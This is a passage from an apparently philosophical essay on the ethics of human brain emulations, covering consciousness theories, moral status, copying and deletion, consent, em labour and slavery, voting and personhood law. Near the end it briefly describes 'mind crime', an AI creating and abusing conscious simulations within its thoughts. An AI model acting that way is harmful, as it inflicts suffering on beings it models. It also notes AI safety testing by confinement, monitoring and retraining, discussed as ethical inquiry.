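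In 2014 this was a conjecture, because nobody can calculate Φ exactly for anything as large as a brain or a commercial chip. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) analysed a much smaller case. They designed a basic stored-program computer to simulate a simple circuit of on-off units, using units of the same kind. The computer reproduced the circuit's function perfectly, but according to the theory it did not have the experience that the circuit had, whatever function the circuit performed.

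They are more careful about people, and conclude that a computer could "possibly" simulate the neurons in a human brain without replicating the person's experience. Marshall and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, claim only that the functions a computer performs don't make it conscious. They say it remains to be studied whether a computer's own physical causal structure might make it conscious.

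There is evidence for the theory. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people who lose most of it don't report any loss of consciousness. Tononi and Koch attribute this to the cerebellum's structure of small modules that work largely independently. They also cite experiments in which researchers sent a magnetic pulse into the cortex and recorded the electrical response. The response was widespread and varied in conscious people, but became local or monotonous in deep sleep or under anaesthesia.

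But a faithful emulation would respond in the same widespread and varied way if someone stimulated its simulated cortex. The experiments connect consciousness with a certain kind of activity, but they can't show whether that activity has to occur in the hardware itself or could be simulated. Many people will also find some of the theory's consequences hard to accept. Tononi and Koch say that a light sensor wired to a single bit of memory would have a tiny amount of experience, so on their view the sensor shares something with a person that a perfect emulation of that person mostly lacks.

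### The same emulation on different machines

Albantakis and Tononi say that an artificial brain, even one made of silicon, would be conscious in the same sense as humans are if its parts affected one another much as neurons do. *The Problem with Phi*, another critique of the theory, reports that Tononi and Koch likewise distinguish electronics with the brain's connections and dynamics from an emulation on a conventional computer.

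If they are right, an emulation's moral status could depend on the hardware it runs on. Suppose DigiDave has been living on brain-like chips and a technician moves him to an ordinary server. He would talk and joke as before, but he would no longer be conscious, so nobody could wrong him. A company could avoid obligations to its emulations by running them on ordinary servers. People planning to be uploaded would therefore want their contracts to specify the hardware.

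Under Bostrom and Shulman's principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in substrate. DigiDave's experience would differ between the two machines, so the principle allows DigiDave's moral status to differ too. The main views disagree about both machines.

| View | Emulation on an ordinary computer | Emulation on chips wired like a brain |
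|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious | Conscious |
| Integrated information theory | Next to no experience | Conscious, if the physical causal structure is close enough |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Not conscious | Not conscious, unless the machine is in some sense alive |
| Searle's biological naturalism | Not conscious just by running the program | Conscious only if the chips have the brain's causal powers |

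Susan Schneider, who doubted that a person could survive a scan, recommends waiting to see. In her book *Artificial You* (2019), she argues against being confident either that machines will be conscious or that they can't be, and proposes a test. Surgeons would replace part of a volunteer's brain, in an area that supports consciousness, with a chip that does the same job, then ask whether anything was missing from the volunteer's experience. If the volunteer reported a loss, and still did with every improved chip, that would be some reason to think that this kind of chip can't support consciousness.

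The test faces the objection that Schwitzgebel and Udell raised against Chalmers, because a chip that does exactly what the neurons did will leave the volunteer's reports unchanged. If the volunteer reported a problem, that would show only that the chip hadn't copied the neurons properly. Even if everyone accepted that the test had succeeded, the result would apply only to chips that physically replace neurons, and many emulations might never run on such hardware.

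### Simulated water

Searle and Seth both compare a simulated brain to simulated weather, which doesn't get anything wet. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that this comparison blurs the distinction between mere simulation and realization. An observer can read the states of a mere simulation as standing for the brain's states, but the same is true of a film of a brain. Realization also requires the machine's own physical states to affect one another as the brain's states do, even when somebody interferes with them. Kanai and Ma think realization is what matters for consciousness.

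They illustrate it with a circuit that has two memory cells. At every step the first cell takes the second's value, and the second takes the first's old value, flipped if the input is 1. Three machines could produce the same outputs as this circuit. The first has two registers that it updates repeatedly. The second lays out the steps as a long chain of separate parts and uses each part once. The third looks up its answers in a stored table. If someone holds the second cell at 1, everything that follows in the machine with registers changes just as it would in the original circuit. The chain has no single part to hold, and nothing in the table corresponds to the cell. Only the first machine therefore realizes the circuit, even though the outputs of all three are the same.

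Kanai and Ma's main result is that if consciousness depends entirely on this kind of causal organization, and an emulation realizes the organization of a conscious brain, then the emulation has the same conscious properties as that brain. They admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They use it to shift the burden of proof to people who deny that an emulation is conscious, who must then name the structure it lacks and explain why consciousness needs it.

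This leaves open most of what someone responsible for an emulation would want to know. Kanai and Ma don't claim to have shown that consciousness depends on organization, or that ordinary computers can realize the organization of a brain. They also can't say at what level of detail to compare the two. On this question they disagree with supporters of integrated information theory, who treat a computer's hardware elements as its units and allow a system to be conscious at only one scale. Kanai and Ma suggest that the units might be combinations of hardware elements, and that more than one scale might count. An emulation could then be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons, regardless of what the transistors were doing. However, they don't claim to have refuted the theory's rule that only one scale can be conscious.

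Seth would accept something close to the conditional. He says that simulating the brain would be guaranteed to produce consciousness only if computation is sufficient for it, and he grants that simulating some things, such as playing chess, amounts to actually doing them. So the dispute is over whether simulating consciousness would produce it, as with chess, or would not, as with rain. The remark about wet computers assumes an answer without supporting it.

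### Status without consciousness

Some philosophers would give an emulation moral status even if it felt nothing. Seth mentions a suggestion by Robert Long and colleagues that it might be wrong to frustrate the preferences of an AI system that isn't conscious. An emulation of an adult would have preferences, at least in a sense that doesn't require consciousness, as well as plans, commitments and reasons for what it did, so views that base moral status on agency would probably include it. We might then have a duty not to thwart its plans even if it had no experiences, but we would have no duty to give it painkillers, because it couldn't feel pain.

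### Acting before anyone knows

The first emulations will almost certainly be of animals, and researchers will have to decide how to treat them before these disputes are settled. Anders Sandberg proposes that people assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly, a cautious rule he calls the principle of assuming the most. Under this rule, an emulated mouse should get the same care as a laboratory mouse, and researchers should not subject it to experiments that would be too cruel for a real one.

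Researchers could also make experiments on the emulated mouse kinder. They could give it a virtual painkiller by changing the simulated neurons as a drug would, or block the output of its pain pathways completely, with no side effects. They could leave out parts of the brain, or run the emulation too briefly for any experience to form. Sandberg warns that all of these methods rely on knowing which circuits produce suffering. If undiscovered circuits also produce it, the mouse could be in distress without anyone realising.

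The rule has the great advantage that people can follow it without settling what consciousness is. Following it takes very few resources for a few mice, but would take more as the number of emulations grew. Marshall and colleagues warn that wrongly ascribing consciousness to machines could divert limited resources to systems that experience nothing, and with millions of emulated people that could be a serious loss to everyone else. The rule may also not be cautious enough for early, faulty emulations. A badly reconstructed mouse might suffer in ways that no healthy mouse does, and researchers who assumed it had only a normal mouse's capacities would not look for such suffering.

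In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide moratorium, lasting until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He fears suffering on an enormous scale, because software is easy to copy. Seth has a similar fear, and adds that people might not recognise the suffering if it looked very different from their own. He doesn't recommend a ban, but he thinks nobody should pursue conscious machines as a goal in itself.

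It would be hard to decide what the moratorium covers. Emulating a mouse on an ordinary computer clearly risks creating consciousness if functionalism is right, but carries almost no such risk if Tononi is right, so regulators would have to take a side in the dispute that made the moratorium seem necessary. A broad moratorium could also block research that might help settle that dispute. Seth notes that even scientists who use computer models to study biological consciousness have to be careful where they draw the line. The moratorium would also be hard to enforce, and it would prevent good artificial lives along with miserable ones. This last objection seems the weakest, because nobody is wronged by not being created, whereas an emulation that suffers would be wronged.

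Bradley and Saad reach a similar conclusion by another route, which doesn't depend on emulations being miserable. They describe Emma, an emulated human whose makers want to be sure she is safe. Developers test an AI system by confining it, monitoring its internal states and putting it in staged situations, and they retrain it if they dislike the results. Doing these things to a human without consent would be gravely wrong, and so would doing them to Emma if she has the same moral status. But releasing her untested could endanger everyone else, particularly if she could think much faster than people or make copies of herself.

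Sandberg's rule doesn't solve the problem for Emma's makers, because treating her as a person rules out most of the tests. Bradley and Saad therefore urge developers not to create a being like Emma until there is a way to make her safe without mistreating her. They accept that this may be unrealistic, since it only works if every capable developer holds back.

For animals, Sandberg's rule is probably enough, provided that researchers watch for kinds of suffering that the original animal wouldn't have had. For humans, delay looks better. It does little harm while nobody is close to emulating a human brain, and the people with the most obvious reason to be impatient, those who hope to be uploaded themselves, can wait if brain preservation works as its advocates hope.

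## Copying, deletion, consent and work

If developers don't wait, more emulated humans may soon follow the first, since making a second takes only another computer. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) examines in detail how this might change work. He calls a human brain emulation an "em" and assumes that ems are cheap to make and easy to copy, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated.

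### Hanson's economy of copies

An employer could train one em and then make a million copies of it, so competition for jobs would drive wages down. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities once employers have about 1,000 scanned humans to choose from and 1,000 useful ways to tweak their minds. Most of the money would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original human. A typical em would run at a thousand times human speed and might work 12 hours of each day it experiences.

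Short-lived copies called spurs would do most of the work because they cost less. A spur starts with all its original's memories, does a task that often takes an hour of its own time, and then ends or retires. Hanson explains in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that an em who works for eight hours and rests for 16 needs hardware for all 24. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends costs a third as much per hour of work, though its employer loses whatever it learned.

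This scenario requires employers to want ems. Hanson assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. He told io9 that, at the pace researchers had described to him, machines would need two to four centuries to match people at most tasks. But by 2026 AI was already doing much of the programming and mathematics that Hanson's ems would have done, while nobody had emulated even a mouse. Ems are therefore unlikely to be the cheapest way to get desk jobs done, and the scenario now looks weak as a forecast. People might still make emulations to outlive their bodies or to study the brain, and those would be just as easy to copy and delete.

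### Happy workers or slaves

Hanson thinks most ems would be glad to exist. They would be poor, with wages that barely covered their running costs, but they need not be hungry, ill or in pain. Virtual reality would give them spectacular leisure for very little money, and they could retire cheaply by running at a slower speed. He also argues that poverty would be less shameful when nearly everyone was poor.

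He doesn't rule out slavery, but he thinks it would yield little profit. A slave owner profits from the difference between what a worker produces and what the worker costs to keep, and that difference is small when wages are near subsistence. His own figure implies a larger profit, though. If an em's work was worth four times the cost of its hardware, an owner who paid only for the hardware could keep three quarters of the value, less the cost of training.

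Bryan Caplan, another economist, was not convinced by this optimistic picture. In a review on Econlib, he asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Employers today rarely use pain to motivate people, but Caplan says this is because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and they worked hard because they feared execution.

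Hanson then read up on historical slavery. In *The Future of Slavery*, he describes control over someone's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights, and a slave as someone for whom other people own all three. He wrote that he still couldn't find a reason to think all ems would be slaves, a conclusion he repeated in *Caplan Debate Status*. (Bradley Hansen complained in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that this quick review of the literature got some things simply wrong.)

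Caplan answered by describing how owners might force emulations to work. An owner makes a few dozen copies of a worker, gives them life-or-death incentives, and sees how much they can do. The owner then threatens all the other copies with horrible pain if they do less. Caplan thought the law wouldn't protect emulations, because most people wouldn't regard them as human, and that owners would have chosen to emulate people too docile to rebel.

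One of Caplan's readers, Peter McCluskey, doubted that owners could keep such a close watch on their ems. An em running at a thousand times human speed experiences almost three years in one calendar day. An owner who checked on it daily would have about as much control as a shipowner had over sailors on a long voyage. The owner could appoint ems as overseers, but McCluskey expected these overseers to sympathize with their staff much as human managers do.

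Neither economist has evidence about whom employers would copy. Caplan admits this in a passage that Hanson quotes in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, but he insists that at least 90 percent of the book's details are wrong if employers would copy docile people who become slaves. Hanson's point about profit shows at most that few people would bother to buy ems. It doesn't show that anyone would protect them. In his first response to Caplan's review, quoted on Econlib (2016), Hanson said he had been careful not to claim that ems wouldn't be slaves.

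Caplan predicts that ems would be enslaved, but this doesn't trouble him because he thinks they wouldn't be conscious. He says they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder, and humans would be fabulously rich. He calls this a great outcome, but it would be an atrocity if the enslaved ems were conscious. He gives no argument in either post that they wouldn't be, so his claim can be only as strong as the doubts that Searle, Seth and Tononi raise.

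### How much sympathy people have

Surveys give some evidence on Caplan's claim that people feel little sympathy for non-humans. Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) report on a national US survey about sentient AI, with 3,500 responses from 2021 and 2023. In 2021, respondents already showed more moral concern for AI welfare than the researchers had predicted.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66 percent of a nationally representative sample from late 2024 supported banning the development of sentient AI, compared with 57 percent of participants on Prolific, an online panel that many researchers use. The Prolific participants also expressed less moral concern for AI, so studies that rely on such panels may understate sympathy. But people can support a ban out of fear, so not all of the 66 percent necessarily sympathize with emulations.

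Doubt about consciousness could do the same damage as lack of sympathy. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports experiments with a total of 3,455 participants, who rated even the most advanced AI imaginable as about as conscious as an ant. Ratings were higher for an exact digital copy of a human brain, and they rose most for an AI that had gradually changed from a human while keeping its memories, like the patient in Chalmers's thought experiment. Individual ratings varied widely.

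Caplan may therefore underrate people's sympathy. But people can express concern in a survey without having to give up cheap labour, which would cost them a great deal. Nine in ten people in the 2024 national sample ate meat, despite any concern they had for farm animals.

### Seven thousand endings a year

Suppose an emulated accountant called Ruth makes 20 temporary copies of herself, called spurs, every day, and each works for an hour and then ends. In a year, 7,300 copies of Ruth end.

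Hanson expects ems to think of the end of a spur as forgetting. In a talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he compares it to going to a party knowing that you won't remember it. On this view, Ruth chooses to forget 7,300 hours of her life a year. If she is otherwise awake for 16 hours a day, she lives through only 5,840 hours a year that she might remember, so she forgets more than half of her waking life.

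The comparison between a spur and a person at a party isn't quite right, because the person wakes up the next day and the spur doesn't. Hanson says ems will be relaxed about ending because it helps them get along, which explains why they would have that attitude but not why it would be correct. An em who dreaded ending would make a bad spur, so employers would copy somebody else.

If each branch becomes a new person when it splits off, 7,300 people die every year. Each has had only an hour of its own, but it loses a future that could have been as long as Ruth's.

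Sandberg suggests a view in between. He points out in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it irreversibly stops someone's experience and identity. An emulation that dies and is restored from a backup loses only the memories formed since the backup, which he calls a partial death. On this view, Ruth's case involves 7,300 partial deaths, each with the loss of one hour of memories. The number of hours is the same as on Hanson's view, but each is a real loss, and any fear or pain a spur felt also counts.

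Ruth could save each spur before it stopped. Hanson thinks ems could afford an archive copy every five minutes of their own time. Stopping a spur would then be reversible in principle, but Ruth would add 7,300 files a year that nobody would probably ever run again.

The age of the backup matters too. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious AI person who dies while parachuting and is restored from a five-month-old backup. Her loss seems rather like amnesia. If her last backup dated from when she was five, the loss would be much more like death, because the restored child would probably grow into somebody else.

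After being restored from a backup, Shriya might also deny responsibility for a crime she committed after the backup was made. If someone had started the backup in a second body straight away, nobody would blame that second Shriya for what the first did later, and it is hard to see why a delay in starting it should matter. Schwitzgebel thinks firefighters should probably save an ordinary human before someone with a recent backup. But if irreplaceable humans always come first, AI persons won't have fully equal rights.

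In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats deletion more lightly, writing that deleting an emulation seems at worst like property damage if other copies exist. He speculates that quantum physics prevents biological brains from being backed up in the same way, which would give humans a different status. But after an hour of separate experience, a copy is no longer identical to any other. McKenzie and colleagues note that deleting branches might be permissible on Hayworth's view of identity as long as the memories persist, but deleting this copy would destroy its memories of that hour. If it was tortured during that hour, restoring a backup wouldn't undo the torture.

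### Agreeing in advance

Ruth presumably agrees to her spurs, and each spur remembers agreeing, but it is unclear whether that is enough for consent. Consent raises other problems too, starting with the scan. Sandberg told Live Science that a scan that destroys the brain is equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

Early scans might also produce brain-damaged emulations. Sandberg thinks their makers would have a duty to look after them and might not be allowed to switch them off. It isn't clear that the makers could even store them while trying to produce a better version. In io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he adds that such an emulation might have rights but a life not worth living, and no way to express its wishes. Koene (2025) has a related worry about developers who discard imperfect emulations while choosing between models.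 The person scanned may have agreed to all of this, but the damaged emulation didn't. If it is a different person, the original's consent seems to count for no more than a parent's consent for a child, which covers only what is good for the child.

An emulation might volunteer a copy of itself for a very painful or even lethal experiment, on the understanding that a backup would replace the copy. Sandberg leaves open whether this would be moral, though current standards for self-experimentation forbid it. Human research subjects can normally withdraw at any time. The copy in pain has the reason to withdraw, so an agreement made before it existed shouldn't bind it.

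Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give it. They also warn that consent isn't always enough. Someone might engineer a mind to consent, or an unusually compliant person might meet employers' demand by making so many copies that they form an enormous exploited underclass, even if nobody threatens them. This is also a reason to be wary of Hanson's happy ems, since a market that copies only people who agree to the work will select for agreement.

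Bostrom and Shulman would avoid creating a mind that was likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created. That seems right, but it is less clear what to do about someone like Ruth, whose life may be mostly pleasant and who would resent being told that she didn't really agree to it.

### Whoever owns the computer

An emulation that refuses also needs a way to enforce its refusal, since anyone with access to its computer could erase or edit the emulation.

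Chomanski compares making an emulation to accepting a genie's offer. The genie will let a frozen embryo grow into a person, but will put an indestructible device in the person's body that lets a man called Balthasar alter their moods and intelligence, or kill them at the press of a button. Accepting would be fine if everyone always acted justly, and monstrous in a world of sadists. In the real world, whether accepting is right depends on what would stop Balthasar from abusing his power.

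Sandberg proposes giving emulations strict privacy and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, perhaps with encryption. Chomanski objects that the people enforcing these rules would be as flawed as the people they policed. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. He would prefer that emulations earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them, switching if the service was bad. They might choose their citizenship in the same way.

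Chomanski's proposal looks optimistic, because emulations earning the wages Hanson predicts would have little to spend on protection. An emulation also can't leave unless whoever controls its hardware releases the file, and that person could secretly keep a copy. The protection agencies would need the power to search private computers, which would reintroduce the enforcement that Chomanski distrusts. He accepts that emulated animals couldn't hire anyone, and suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep some of the damages.

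Searching a computer might not be enough if the victim existed inside another mind. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "mind crime", in which an AI creates conscious beings within its own thoughts and abuses them. For example, an AI that wanted to know how Ruth would react to a threat might model her in so much detail that the model was terrified, then discard it. They think regulators may need to monitor an AI's private thoughts. To protect everyone else's privacy, a digital inspector could look at everything, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories, which would put it in much the same position as one of Ruth's spurs.

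### Votes and legal persons

Under one person, one vote, Ruth could make her 20 spurs on election day and cast 21 votes. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change that rule or regulate the creation of such minds. Hanson agrees that one vote per em would work badly. He thinks weighting votes by speed could work, but only with intrusive monitoring. Such weighting would also favour the rich, who could afford to run faster.

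Allowing one vote per original human would prevent ballot stuffing, but copies who had lived apart for decades would have to share that vote. Limits on copying seem better, because everyone who already exists would keep an equal vote. But they conflict with two of the rights for emulations that the journalist George Dvorsky proposed in 2010, the right to copy oneself and the right not to be shut down against one's will. If both were absolute, anyone with enough hardware could win an election by copying themselves.

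The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt argued in *Virtually Human* (2014) that a living person and their digital copy should share one legal identity. That might work for two, but it would be much harder with a million copies. Kamil Muzyka's *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (2013) treats emulated humans as a separate category, alongside artificial intelligences.

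American state laws don't make that distinction. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. A lawyer for an emulation could argue that its intelligence was human and merely copied, but a court could easily decide that the ban applied because the emulation would still be software. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 left less room for argument, because it defined AI to include any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions.

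### Copies in fiction

Novelists and screenwriters have imagined these situations from the copy's point of view. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), poorer Copies run slowly because they can't afford more computing power. One Copy wakes up and tries to end his existence, but finds that his original has disabled the option. In "White Christmas", a 2014 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a copy of a woman refuses to run her original's household. To make her give in, a technician speeds up her time so that she spends months alone with nothing to do while he waits a few seconds.

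The short story "Lena" (2021), by the writer qntm, is written as an encyclopedia entry about the first human brain scan that could be run. The scientist who volunteered for the scan loses control of the file, and other people run copies of him for every kind of work. The entry uses the same flat tone to explain how to keep a copy cooperative as it does to give the size of the file.
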